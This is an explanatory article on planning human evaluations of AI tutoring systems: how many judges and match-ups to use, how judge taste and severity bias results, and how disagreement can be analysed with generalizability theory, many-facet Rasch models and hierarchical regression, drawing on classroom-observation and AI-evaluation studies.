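The district mainly wants to know which tutor is better overall. Eight judges for every conversation would be far too many for that, because a mistake about one match-up matters little if there are many others. But the comparison has a source of error that more match-ups can't reduce.

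Suppose each judge gives a graded preference from −3 to +3, where a positive number favours A. (If judges only choose A, B or a tie, the district can count those as 1, −1 and 0. The reasoning is the same, but the variances will be smaller.) Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average, and this example has three variances:

- The true preference varies between match-ups by 1.0, because A handles some students and topics better than others.
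- Each single judgement adds a variance of 2.0, because a judge may misread something or react to a detail that others ignore.
- Judges' general taste for A over B varies by 0.15. Mrs Hale likes tutors that ask questions, so she tends to favour A whatever the scenario.

These are invented values, chosen to be plausible. If the judges share the work equally, the standard error of the average preference, which is roughly how far it is likely to be from the truth, is given by

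$$SE^2 = \frac{1.0}{N} + \frac{2.0}{NK} + \frac{0.15}{J}$$

The company's 150 judgements can therefore produce quite different results:

| Match-ups (*N*) | Judgements of each (*K*) | Different judges (*J*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 3 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 150 | 1 | 30 | 0.16 |

With only three judges, differences in taste alone contribute a standard error of 0.22. Even if those three judged a million match-ups, their result would be less certain than one from thirty people who made 150 judgements between them.

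A judge's severity cancels out when she compares two conversations, but her tastes don't. Suppose the conversations deserve scores of *a* and *b*, and Mrs Hale adds *h* to every score and another *t* when the tutor asks questions, which only tutor A does. The difference between her scores is (*a* + *h* + *t*) − (*b* + *h*), or *a* − *b* + *t*. Because the extra *t* is in every match-up she reads, another hundred match-ups won't average it out, but adding judges with other tastes will.

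Differences in the judges' tastes count as error only when the judges stand in for other teachers. If only six teachers in the district will ever use the product, and all six are judges, the last term drops out of the formula. If the six come from a staff of twelve, about half of that term remains. A company that wants to say "teachers prefer our tutor" needs the whole term, because its judges represent thousands of teachers who weren't asked.

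The number of judges also overstates a panel's variety if a few people make most of the judgements. If one of thirty judges makes half the judgements and the others share the rest equally, the panel is only about as varied as one of four judges who each make the same number. This can easily happen online when anyone may score as many items as they like.

### New match-ups or second opinions

Ignoring differences in taste between judges, 150 match-ups judged once each give a standard error of 0.14, while 50 judged three times each give 0.18. Judging a new match-up reduces the error more than rejudging an old one because it adds a new conversation as well as a new judgement.

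The comparison is less one-sided when conversations are expensive. Someone has to play the student with both tutors before anyone can judge a match-up. If producing a match-up costs *c* times as much as judging it, the most economical number of judgements for each is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{2.0}{1.0} \times c}$$

If producing a match-up costs the same as judging it once, this gives 1.4 judgements per match-up, so one or two are enough. Judging everything three times makes sense only if producing a match-up costs about four and a half times as much as judging it once. That might be true of sessions with real students, but it's unlikely when adults play the students in short chats.

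New match-ups should also use new scenarios where possible, because fifteen conversations about 1/2 + 1/3 are little help in judging how a tutor teaches dividing fractions. Suppose half the variance between match-ups comes from the scenario and half from the particular conversation. If the district gets its 150 match-ups by running 10 scenarios 15 times each, the standard error is 0.26 instead of 0.14, again leaving taste aside.

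Some repeated judging is still necessary. If every match-up gets a single judgement, the district sees results that vary by about 3.0 in total, but it can't tell whether 1.0 comes from the match-ups and 2.0 from the judging or the other way round. It also can't measure agreement, and has no basis for choosing *K* next time. A couple of dozen match-ups with two judgements each are usually enough to estimate the split roughly.

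### What classroom observation found

This way of reasoning comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963. The theory splits the variation in scores into several sources at once, whereas an ordinary reliability figure usually deals with one source of error. A first study, the G-study, estimates the size of each source. A second, the D-study, uses those estimates to calculate how reliable scores would be with other combinations of judges and occasions, without trying them all.

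Schools needed this theory long before chatbot tutors existed, because they had to decide how many lessons and how many observers it takes to judge a teacher fairly. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, had nine trained raters watch three videotaped lessons by each of eight middle-school maths teachers. These are the sources of variation in their scores for the richness of the mathematics:

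| Source | Share of variance | What it would be in the district's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 42.5% | Real differences between tutors |
| Lessons by the same teacher | 10.5% | One conversation going better than another |
| Raters | 6.2% | Severity |
| Particular raters favouring particular teachers | 7.8% | Taste |
| Everything else | 33.0% | Noise in single judgements |

One rater watching one lesson gave a reliability of only 0.45. With four viewings per teacher, Hill and colleagues estimate 0.69 for one rater watching four lessons, 0.71 for two raters who both watch the same two lessons, and 0.67 for four raters watching the same lesson. Their variances imply that reliability would be higher, about 0.77, if four raters each watched a different lesson by the same teacher, a plan they don't list. Among the plans they do list, reaching 0.77 takes two raters and three lessons,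 or six viewings. Like the district's thirty judges, the four raters do better because no single rater's taste or single lesson counts for too much.

Eight teachers are too few to estimate these variances precisely, and Hill and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other instruments. Their results also differed between qualities. Some raters favoured particular teachers when scoring richness, but there was no sign of this when they scored how much students took part in the reasoning.

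The study also shows why the district needs more judges to decide whether A is good enough than to decide whether A beats B. With two raters and three lessons, the reliability for student participation was 0.81 for ranking teachers but only 0.60 for comparing them with a fixed standard. It was lower because raters differed a lot in how severely they scored participation, and those differences don't cancel out when teachers are compared with a fixed standard. To reach 0.81 for that comparison, Hill and colleagues would have needed at least three more raters per lesson and three more lessons per teacher.

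High agreement between raters was a poor guide to whether a criterion distinguished one teacher from another. Raters agreed 83% of the time on whether a teacher developed general rules from examples, mostly because teachers hardly ever did so, and differences between teachers explained none of the variation in scores. They agreed only 55% of the time on mathematical language, yet differences between teachers explained 42% of the variation. An evaluator who kept only the criteria with high agreement would have dropped mathematical language, the criterion that best distinguished teachers.

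A larger study tested what a second observer adds. Ho and Kane (2013), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, asked 129 principals, assistant principals and experienced teachers in Hillsborough County, Florida, to score videos of 67 teachers. Each observer gave 24 scores. According to the MET project's summary, *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), reliability was 0.51 when one of the teacher's own administrators scored one lesson. It rose to 0.58 when the same administrator scored a second lesson, and to 0.67 when a different administrator from the school scored the second lesson instead.

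The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.68 for two independent scores that each have a reliability of 0.51. Adding a second lesson therefore gave nearly the full benefit of a second independent score when a different observer scored it, but less than half when the same observer did. Ho and Kane also found that an observer's good or bad impression of a teacher from the first few videos tended to last, which helps explain the difference. The same could happen to a district judge who reads several conversations in a row and recognises tutor A by its style.

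Shorter observations leave time for more observers. In Hillsborough, scores based on the first 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60% as reliable as scores for the full lesson and took a third of the time. But Hill and colleagues found that watching only the first 30 minutes cut the reliability for student participation from 0.46 to 0.32 with one rater and one lesson, though it didn't reduce the reliability for richness. Shortening the transcripts would be risky for the district, because a judge who read only the opening of tutor A's fractions lesson would miss the "idk".

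### What the AI simulations recommend

Researchers who test language models also have to choose between more items and more ratings of each, and their recent advice seems to contradict the calculation above. Korn and Welty, two Google researchers, say in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that most evaluations use one to five raters per item, that this is often too few, and that reliable results often take more than ten. The district might conclude that it should put all its judges on a dozen match-ups.

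The advice comes from simulations, because no dataset has enough items, and enough ratings of each, to try every combination. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical models to real ratings of offensive and toxic posts. They then generated artificial ratings, along with answers from two artificial AI models. Model A answered as people did, and model B did too, but with some distortion added. Because A was built to be better, the researchers could check how easily each combination of items and ratings per item revealed the difference.

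The best combination of items and raters depended on the scoring method. One method measured how far each model's average answer was from the human average, and it benefited most from extra ratings. Even with 1,000 items, it needed at least 25 raters for each. Another method counted the items on which model A came closer to the human average than model B, and it benefited more from extra items. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, more ratings might change A's to 0.11, but A would still be closer. The district's match-ups are more like the counting method.

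Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". They tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 for each item. One of their sources was a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. For data like these, and a fairly large difference between the models, the smallest budgets that detected the difference were:

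| What the evaluator compares with the models' answers | Total ratings | Ratings per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The most common human answer | 1,000 | 1 |
| The whole spread of human answers | 500 | 80 |

When the goal was to find the most common answer, collecting fewer ratings per item on more items was clearly better. In one simulation based on toxic comments, with a total of 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one rating for each of 2,500 comments, and 70% of the time with five ratings for each of 500. But an evaluator who wants to know how people divide over an item needs many people to rate it, because one or two ratings can't show whether opinion is split 90 to 10 or 60 to 40.

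To learn which tutor teachers prefer on average, a district should collect many comparisons between tutors, with one or two judgements each. If it wants to know whether teachers are evenly divided over tutor A's refusal to explain after a student types "idk", it should show that one conversation to twenty or thirty of them. It can do both, as long as it doesn't use the opinions on that one conversation to claim that A is better in general.

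The simulations also leave out *J*. Homan and colleagues ignore who gave each rating, which they say is valid for a large pool in which each person rates at most one item. Some online studies fit that description, but the simulated budgets are too optimistic for a small panel, such as six teachers reading 25 match-ups each. Pandita and colleagues add that they couldn't afford to check their results by collecting new human ratings.

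Better evidence for the district comes from machine translation, where the judges were a small group of professionals. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from 13 translators. For each document, three of the translators rated every system's translation. The researchers then simulated thousands of smaller studies by sampling these ratings and checked how often a repeat study would rank the systems in the same order, counting only pairs that the first study had clearly separated. One rating for each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings for half as many documents.

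The way ratings were divided among translators mattered even more. When the same translator rated every system's version of a document, the rankings of English-to-German systems were about twice as stable as when the researchers assigned the versions freely. The translator's severity cancels out in the comparison, as a teacher's does when the district has one teacher read both conversations in a match-up. Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per item and studied only translation, so the exact gains may not carry over to tutoring.

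### From a pilot to a plan

To plan its own comparison, the district should start with a pilot in which all six teachers judge the same 10 match-ups. This is a crossed design, where every judge scores every item, so the district can separate the three variances. To estimate the variance for taste, it averages each teacher's 10 preferences and calculates the variance of the six averages. With the variances in the example, the result should be 0.15 for taste plus 2.0/10 for noise, or 0.35. The district then subtracts the 0.2 for noise to get the variance for taste.

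Six teachers are too few to estimate reliably how much teachers' tastes vary. If the true taste variance is 0.15, the estimate from a pilot like this could easily fall anywhere between zero and 0.7. A district that gets zero may wrongly conclude that two judges would be plenty. It's safer to assume a moderate taste variance whatever the pilot shows, and to check how well the plan would work if the variance were twice as large.

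The next step is to decide the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose A costs more, and the district would pay extra only if teachers preferred it by at least 0.5 on the seven-point scale. With the example's variances, a preference of 0.5 means that about 61% of judgements would lean towards A. The district shouldn't use the pilot's difference as its target, because with 10 match-ups and six teachers the pilot's standard error is 0.40, so the difference it found could be far from the true one.

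Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Evaluators commonly aim for 80%. With the usual 5% significance test, 80% power requires a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8, or 0.18 for a difference of 0.5. The district can put 0.18 into the formula to find how many match-ups each size of panel would need if each match-up is judged once. The last column assumes four hours of training for each teacher and 20 minutes to read and judge each match-up.

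| Judges | Match-ups needed | Match-ups per judge | Hours of training and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No number is enough | – | – |
| 6 | 438 | 73 | 170 |
| 12 | 156 | 13 | 100 |
| 30 | 112 | About 4 | 157 |

Six judges could do it in theory, but each would have to read for 24 hours, and somebody would have to produce 876 conversations. Twelve is the cheapest panel here. The best number depends heavily on the cost of training, which the district can reduce. Only the criteria about the tutor's actions require training, so the district could keep its six trained teachers for those and ask many more teachers for a preference on a few match-ups each. That would give it a large panel for the question that depends most on taste.

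If the district does train twelve, it could assign the work like this:

1. Produce 156 match-ups, covering as many different scenarios as possible.
2. Give each teacher 11 match-ups that nobody else reads, chosen at random. That uses 132 of them.
3. Arrange the twelve teachers in a ring and give each pair of neighbours two of the remaining 24 match-ups to judge separately. Every teacher then shares four match-ups with colleagues and makes 15 judgements in all.
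4. Have the same teacher read both conversations in a match-up, and balance which tutor comes first within each teacher's set.

This comes to 180 judgements, with a standard error of about 0.18 and a power of 81%. The 24 repeated judgements add almost nothing to the power, but they let the district measure agreement and estimate the variances again from real data. If the taste variance were 0.30, the power would be only 67%, so a cautious district would recruit a few more teachers. It should also round up because these calculations treat the variances as known, and estimating them from twelve people makes the test a little less powerful.

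The ring matters because it connects all the judges, directly or through others. Riley and colleagues' seven German translators overlapped in a similar way. The first three rated one set of documents, the second to fourth rated the next, and so on around the ring. Their six Chinese translators formed two separate groups with no documents in common. If one group gives lower scores, nobody can tell whether it is stricter or its documents were harder to translate. Hill and colleagues describe the same problem in schools where each principal observes only their own staff. Two teachers at different schools with the same score may not be equally good, because no one has scored both.

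With more than two tutors, the assignment has to connect the tutors as well. If the district adds a third product, C, there are three pairs to compare, and every judge should get some match-ups from each. Otherwise Mrs Hale might judge all the match-ups between A and B while Mr Brandt judges all those between B and C. A could then look better than C because of which teacher judged which match-ups. With six products there are 15 pairs, too many for each teacher to cover evenly. The district can leave some pairs out, as long as a chain of comparisons still connects every two tutors and several judges compare each remaining pair.

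### When two or three judges are enough

Published evaluations often use two or three judges per item, which can be sensible. In the LearnLM study of December 2024, about three reviewers read each pair of conversations, but they came from a pool of more than 200. In another paper, "three judges per item" may mean that the same three colleagues read everything. With the variances used here, the taste error is about 0.03 with the large pool and 0.22 with the three colleagues.

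A small panel is more likely to mislead when the analysis ignores which judge made each judgement. Suppose three people judge 50 match-ups each and the evaluator treats the results as 150 independent opinions. The calculated standard error will be about 0.14, but the true one is 0.29. If the two tutors are equally good, the evaluator will report a significant difference about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Adding match-ups with the same three judges makes this worse, because the calculated error keeps shrinking but the error from relying on only three people's tastes does not.

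Three judges can be enough if the difference is large. If teachers prefer A by a full point on the seven-point scale, three people who each judge 50 match-ups have about a 93% chance of detecting it by the same calculation, although that figure is optimistic with so few people. Three can also be enough for a criterion such as whether the reply contains the final answer, because judges following a clear rule rely little on personal taste. The district could reasonably have two or three trained teachers check for that. To learn which tutor teachers would rather use, it should spend the same money on more teachers, even if each reads only a few conversations.

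## What to do when judges still disagree

Even trained judges with clear criteria will disagree about some conversations, and the right remedy depends on why. If Mr Brandt misread a reply, he can quickly correct his score. But if he thinks tutor A teaches badly, changing his score would discard an opinion the district asked for. Agreement statistics don't show which of these happened. In *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, the Center for Assessment warns that such statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in a set of scores.

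### Finding the cause

Most disagreements have one of five causes, and each leaves different signs:

| Cause | The judges' written reasons | Scoring the same item again | Where the disagreements fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | One reason doesn't match the transcript | The judge changes her answer | Anywhere |
| An unclear criterion | Both judges cite the same words but apply the rule differently | The judges repeat their answers or waver | On one criterion, for one kind of reply |
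| Missing context | The judges make different guesses about the student | They move closer once they learn the missing fact | On particular scenarios or short excerpts |
| Severity | The judges see the same faults, but one takes off more for them | Both repeat their scores | By about the same amount for both tutors |
| A difference about teaching | The judges describe the same event, and only one approves | Both repeat their scores | In opposite directions for tutors with different styles |

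Written reasons are often enough to identify the cause of a disagreement. In *EduFair-Bench*, the AI judge mistakenly gave a tutor credit for a question the tutor had answered itself, which the rubric excludes. In the same conversation, the AI judge and the human judge also disagreed about a task in which the student had to guess a name. The AI judge counted it as asking the student to "identify" something, which the rubric rewards, while the human judge saw it as recalling vocabulary. Both readings of "identify" are reasonable, so the district would need to rewrite the rule.

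Judges should write down their reasons before they know that anyone disagrees, because a judge defending a score may think of a better reason than the one she had when she gave it.

Repeat items show how much of the judges' disagreement could come from slips. Suppose Mrs Hale and Mr Brandt each score some replies twice, a few weeks apart, and each changes 10% of their answers. If slips were the only problem, the two judges would also disagree with each other on about 10% of replies. If they actually disagree on 30%, their settled opinions must differ on about a quarter of the replies. (This is more than 30% minus 10% because slips hide some real differences as well as creating false ones.) Judges who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are, so the true share could be somewhat lower than a quarter.

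The district can tell whether judges differ in strictness or in their views on teaching by comparing each judge's average scores for the two tutors. If Mrs Hale averages 4.2 for A and 3.6 for B, and Mr Brandt averages 3.2 and 2.6, he is a point stricter but prefers A by the same margin. If he instead averages 3.0 for A and 3.8 for B, he prefers B, and adjusting his scores for strictness won't change that.

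The district can test whether missing context caused a disagreement by supplying that context. Suppose one teacher thinks the student has already learned common denominators and another thinks she hasn't. The district can tell both that she learned them last week and ask them to score the conversation again. If they now agree, the missing fact caused the disagreement rather than their views of teaching, and the scenario should include it.

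### TutorMoments

Zhang and colleagues' TutorMoments project shows how hard it can be to separate these causes, even when experienced judges explain themselves at length. One teacher would read the transcript of a real online lesson and mark a moment when the human tutor had to choose between supporting the student and challenging her. Several teachers then separately described what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how well it worked, in about 82 words on average. Altogether, 27 maths teachers described 1,536 moments from 122 lessons, with about 3.5 teachers for each moment.

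The teachers usually gave reasons that another reader could check. One wrote that it was time for support because the student had said she needed help. Another wrote that, at the start of a new problem, the student had said she didn't need help, so the tutor should have challenged her instead of walking her through every step.

A language model turned these descriptions into labels, which matched a researcher's own on 96% of a sample of 200. By these labels, all the teachers who gave a view agreed 68% of the time about support and 63% of the time about challenge. Full agreement is a demanding standard, since three teachers who each departed at random from the usual answer one time in eight would all agree only 67% of the time. But teachers who recommended support usually didn't mention challenge, and vice versa. A teacher who wrote only "challenge her" may therefore not have counted as disagreeing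 with colleagues who wrote "support her", so the percentages could overstate how often teachers agreed.

Zhang and colleagues think the disagreement probably reflects real differences in professional judgement, but they admit that some of it is noise from their own design. A marked moment could cover many turns, so teachers may have had different points within it in mind. In the district's fractions lesson, a teacher thinking of "is it 2/5" might recommend challenge and one thinking of "idk" might recommend support, although they would agree about both messages. After the first round, the researchers also changed the instructions to ask teachers to say explicitly whether the moment called for support or challenge. They plan to have teachers judge more precise points.

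For the test itself, the researchers treated the majority's label as the correct answer and dropped ties. This left 738 moments for support and 260 for challenge. The researchers don't report how many of the other 538 were ties and how many were dropped for another reason. Dropping ties makes the standard easier to defend, but it also removes moments on which experienced teachers were evenly divided, and those may be the hardest for a tutor to handle. Whether a moment was kept also depended partly on how many teachers judged it. A two-to-two split is a tie, but without one of those four teachers, the same moment would have had a "correct" answer.

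The final test used 260 moments of each kind. Human tutors gave suitable support in 45.8% of the support moments and a suitable challenge in 18.2% of the challenge moments. They avoided helping too much in 49.6% of all moments. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8%, 83.1% and 89.6% on the same measures. These results don't show that it tutors better than people do, because the human tutors were volunteers and college students, and the teachers had deliberately picked moments where the tutoring could have gone better. Ai2 therefore calls the human scores a reference and "not a ceiling". The model's instructions also described the choice that the test rewards.

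The scores came from an automated scorer, which was much better at recognising support than challenge. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the teachers' descriptions and found an F1 of 0.93 for support but 0.64 for challenge. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The scorer found 55% of the challenges that teachers had described, and 76% of the challenges it reported matched the teachers' descriptions. If it made the same errors on the human tutors' test results, their true score for challenge would be about 25% rather than 18%. Some of these apparent errors may come from the teachers' descriptions, since a teacher could leave out a challenge that didn't seem important.

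The scorer's results also depended on how the researchers combined the teachers' opinions. When one teacher's complaint was enough to establish that a tutor had helped too much, 72% of the scorer's flags were correct, but only 36% of the same flags were correct when it took complaints from two teachers.

### Six remedies and what each one loses

Suppose five teachers score how tutor A handled the student who typed "idk". Three who generally favour questions give it 5, 5 and 4, and two who favour explanations each give it 1. The district could report this in six ways:

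| Remedy | Result | What the district loses |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion until everyone agrees | Depends on who persuades whom | The independent scores |
| A deciding judge | 5, 4 or 1, depending on who decides | Everyone else's opinion |
| Majority vote, with 4 or 5 counting as good | "Good" | The size of the minority, since 3 to 2 counts the same as 5 to 0 |
| Average | 3.2 | The split, since nobody gave a 3 |
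| The whole distribution | 5, 5, 4, 1, 1 | A single answer |
| Results by group of judges | 4.7 and 1.0 | Precision, since each group has only two or three teachers |

Discussion works well when judges disagree because of a slip or an unclear rule. Shin and colleagues, who studied a tutor for C++ programmers, had their two experts settle disputed training cases by consensus and add them to the examples that guided later scoring. But they kept each expert's original answers for the analysis. The district should also keep teachers' original answers, since a teacher may give in only because a colleague is more senior or more stubborn.

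Having a deciding judge settle split votes is quick and suits questions that have a right answer, such as whether a tutor's arithmetic is correct. On questions of taste, this judge can determine the whole result. Suppose two teachers read 100 match-ups between tutor A, which asks questions, and tutor B, which explains. They agree on 60, with 30 wins for each tutor, and split on the other 40. A decider who likes questions could give all 40 to A, which would then win 70 to 30. A decider who likes explanations could reverse that score.

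Majority voting removes many random errors, but it can exaggerate a preference, especially with a large panel. If 60% of teachers prefer tutor A in every match-up, A will win about 68% of match-ups decided by five randomly chosen teachers and about 85% of those decided by 25.

Majority voting can reverse a result. Suppose five teachers judge each of 20 match-ups between A and B. A wins 12 of them by 3 to 2, and B wins 8 by 5 to 0. By majority, A wins 12 to 8, but B has 64 of the 100 individual votes. The majority result supports a claim about how many situations A handles better, while the individual votes support a claim about how often teachers prefer it. The district should publish both when they have different winners.

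Averages keep more information than majority votes, but an average of 3.2 could come from a divided panel or from five teachers who all thought the reply was mediocre. Reporting the full distribution of scores shows which it was. It doesn't explain why the judges disagreed, though, and estimating the proportions for a single conversation takes many judges.

Reporting by group is more useful when the district can define the groups before anyone reads a transcript. For example, it could ask each teacher, "When a student is stuck, do you more often ask another question or show a step?" If it instead divided the teachers by whether they preferred A or B, it would find two groups every time, even if the scores were random.

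To show that teachers and students disagree, an evaluator has to ask both groups the same question and test the difference between their answers. The medical trial in *LearnLM* asked physicians and medical students different questions, so their separate results don't necessarily mean that they disagree. The physicians consistently preferred Google's tutor, and their preference averaged 6.1% for teaching quality. The students' strongest preference was larger, at 9.9% for how enjoyable the tutor was, but their results were too uncertain to be decisive.

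Sometimes nobody knows in advance how the judges divide into groups. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, a study of how people label racist texts, uses a statistical model to sort judges into clusters with similar patterns of answers. Each text then gets a separate score from each cluster instead of one consensus label. This could suit a company with hundreds of judges, but with only six teachers, an apparent cluster could easily be due to chance.

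For the "idk" conversation, the district should publish the distribution of votes and the results by group. If its schools have a policy on when teachers should explain, whoever is responsible for that policy can use it to choose between the tutors. Without such a policy, the district should report that teachers disagree about what A did, because another vote wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### How one strict judge creates a false gap

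Severity is easier to deal with, because a statistical model can estimate it and subtract it. To see why this might be necessary, suppose tutors A and B are equally good and all their conversations deserve 3.5. Mrs Hale scores them accurately, but Mr Brandt gives everything a point less. He scores 20% of A's conversations and 80% of B's, and she scores the rest. Their averages are:

- Tutor A: 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.3
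- Tutor B: 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.7

Tutor A leads by 0.6, although the tutors are identical. Reading more conversations would only make the district more confident in this false gap. But there is no gap within each judge's scores, since Mrs Hale gives both tutors 3.5 and Mr Brandt gives both 2.5. A statistical model makes this within-judge comparison for many judges at once.

According to *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity*, differences in judges' severity affect raw scores unless every judge scores every performance on every item. To compare two tutors, it is enough for each judge to score both equally often. A district that does this needs a statistical model to adjust for severity mainly if something goes wrong, such as two teachers dropping out halfway through.

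If Mr Brandt scores all of B's conversations and none of A's, no model can separate his strictness from a real difference between A and B. A gap of one point could mean that he is strict or that B is worse.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The Rasch model describes a test-taker's chance of answering a question correctly, using the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, proposed adding the judge's severity. For a yes-or-no criterion, the resulting many-facet Rasch model is

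$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{quality} - \text{difficulty of the criterion} - \text{severity of the judge}$$

where *p* is the chance that the judge says yes. The equation that Shin and colleagues used for the C++ tutor is this model with an extra term for whether the student had supplied enough information. Software works backwards from the scores to find the qualities, difficulties and severities that explain them best.

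For a scale with more than two scores, the model compares each score with the one below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here θ is quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty and ρ is the judge's severity. The extra term, $\tau_k$, is how hard it is to get from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. In some versions each judge has their own τ values, so the model can also describe a judge who avoids the top and bottom scores.

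The judges' assignments have to overlap, but the overlap can be small. *Judging Plans and Facets* describes a simulation in which 32 people each write three essays and 12 judges each score eight of them. Only one judge scores each essay. The judges are still connected because different judges score essays by the same person, but the estimates are less precise. The district could similarly link its judges through the tutors, but it would have to assign conversations at random. Otherwise a teacher who happened to get A's worst conversations would look strict.

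Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 judges gave to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems but also human writers. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems, but after the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good or bad in the raw scores because of who scored them.

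There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. Most judges scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh or lenient judge should have shifted every source's raw average by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source, because a single model of all the sources didn't give stable estimates. Separately fitted models don't automatically share a scale, so the new ranking may partly reflect small differences between the 19 scales. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and the example is better evidence that adjustments can change a ranking than that this one improved it.

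### What the Rasch model takes for granted

The basic model works only if all the judges would put the conversations in the same order. As *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out, judges in this model can differ in how many performances they pass, but each is more likely to pass a better performance than a worse one. The model therefore can't represent the disagreement between Mrs Hale and Mr Brandt. If the district uses it anyway, it will get one quality estimate for each conversation, somewhere between the two judges' opinions.

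Each teacher's severity also has to stay constant across criteria and over time. But a teacher might be strict about giving answers away and lenient about tone, or become stricter as the week goes on. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews newer versions of the model that relax some of these assumptions, and proposes one that relaxes more of them. Each relaxed assumption adds more numbers to estimate, and a panel of six teachers may not provide enough scores to estimate them well.

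The scores must also be independent once the model has allowed for quality, difficulty and severity. A halo effect breaks this rule, because a judge who likes the tutor's first reply may then say yes to everything. Several judges' scores for the same conversation can cause a similar problem. If the model counts each score as separate evidence about the tutor, six judges' scores for one lesson will carry as much weight as scores for six lessons. Patz (2002) compares the facets model with a hierarchical alternative, which treats judges' scores as imperfect measures of the score each piece of work deserved.

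*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) follows the strict Rasch tradition, which treats a poor fit between the scores and the model as information about the judges, the criteria or the quality being measured. Many statisticians would instead look for a more flexible model. If Mr Brandt's scores fit badly, he may be careless, or he may be the only teacher who noticed that A leaves stuck students without help. The district should read his reasons before it changes the model or removes him from the panel.

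Sachdeva and Boudol also found a fault in a rating scale that an agreement figure would have hidden. They had nine language models label hateful comments, using questions with up to five ordered answers. The models agreed well on the question about violence, with an alpha of 0.758, but the steps between the answers were out of order, so some middle answers were never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment was. If the same happens with a district's "to some extent" label, the district should redefine that label or merge it with another.

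### Hierarchical regression

Google's LearnLM team used a different kind of model, a hierarchical regression. In outline, each comparative score in *LearnLM* is

$$\text{preference} = \text{average preference} + \text{judge's effect} + \text{scenario's effect} + \text{error}$$

The first term is what the evaluator wants to measure. The judge's effect accounts for one reviewer favoring a tutor more than others do, and the scenario's effect accounts for a tutor doing better with some students and topics. Because the same people reviewed many conversations, leaving out these effects would have made the team's results look more certain than they were.

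The regression treats the judges as a sample from a larger group and estimates how much that group varies. It then pulls its estimates for extreme judges towards the average, especially if they have scored little. Suppose judges' tastes have a variance of 0.15 and everything else adds a variance of 3.0 to a single judgement, as in the example used to plan the district's panel. Mr Brandt's scores are on average one point more favourable to B than the panel's. After four match-ups, the model would estimate his real leaning at only 0.17 points, because four scores could easily differ that much by chance. After 40 match-ups, the estimate would be 0.67 points.

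This regression treats the steps on a seven-point scale as equal, so moving from "about the same" to "slightly better" counts as much as moving from "better" to "much better". It also usually assumes that judges' effects follow a bell curve, with most judges near the middle. If half the teachers prefer A by a point and half prefer B by a point, the average preference is zero, even though every teacher has a preference. The district should therefore publish the spread of the judges' effects with the average, and plot the effects to see whether they form two groups.

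The choice of terms in a regression also affects its estimate of uncertainty. The LearnLM team's regressions had terms for the reviewer and the scenario but apparently none for the particular pair of conversations, although about three reviewers read each pair. If the person playing the student happened to make one conversation easier, all three reviewers would have seen the result, but the regression would have treated their ratings as independent evidence. The scenario term accounts for only part of this, so the published uncertainty may be somewhat too small.

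### Checking a published model

A model's results can also be wrong for ordinary reasons, and readers can sometimes see this in the published tables. Shin and colleagues had two experts judge 249 replies from the C++ tutor on five criteria, for a total of 2,490 yes-or-no verdicts. They concluded from their model that the tutor had most trouble with diagnosis (identifying and locating the student's mistake). But the experts said yes least often on a different criterion, whether the guidance was relevant to the student's problem.

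In this study, the two orders should match. Both experts judged every reply on every criterion, so no criterion had stricter judges or worse replies than another. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* states that the raw scores contain all the information the model uses to estimate difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* proves the equivalent result for ability in the simpler Rasch model. Intuitively, if the criterion with fewer yeses had the lower difficulty, swapping the two difficulties would always fit the verdicts better.

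The term for the student's information could change this order slightly, but its effects are far too small to explain the reversal. The table compares the experts' verdicts with the rates implied by the published difficulties. The calculation allows for that term and assumes that the replies' quality has a standard deviation of 1, as the study reports.

| Criterion | Experts said yes | Published difficulty | Implied rate | Implied rate with topic effects |
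|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 52% | 1.52 | 25% | 52% |
| Locates the mistake | 51% | 1.55 | 25% | 51% |
| Gives relevant guidance | 40% | 0.00 | 53% | 39% |
| Guidance is accurate | 89% | −1.58 | 86% | 89% |
| Next steps are correct | 85% | −1.49 | 86% | 85% |

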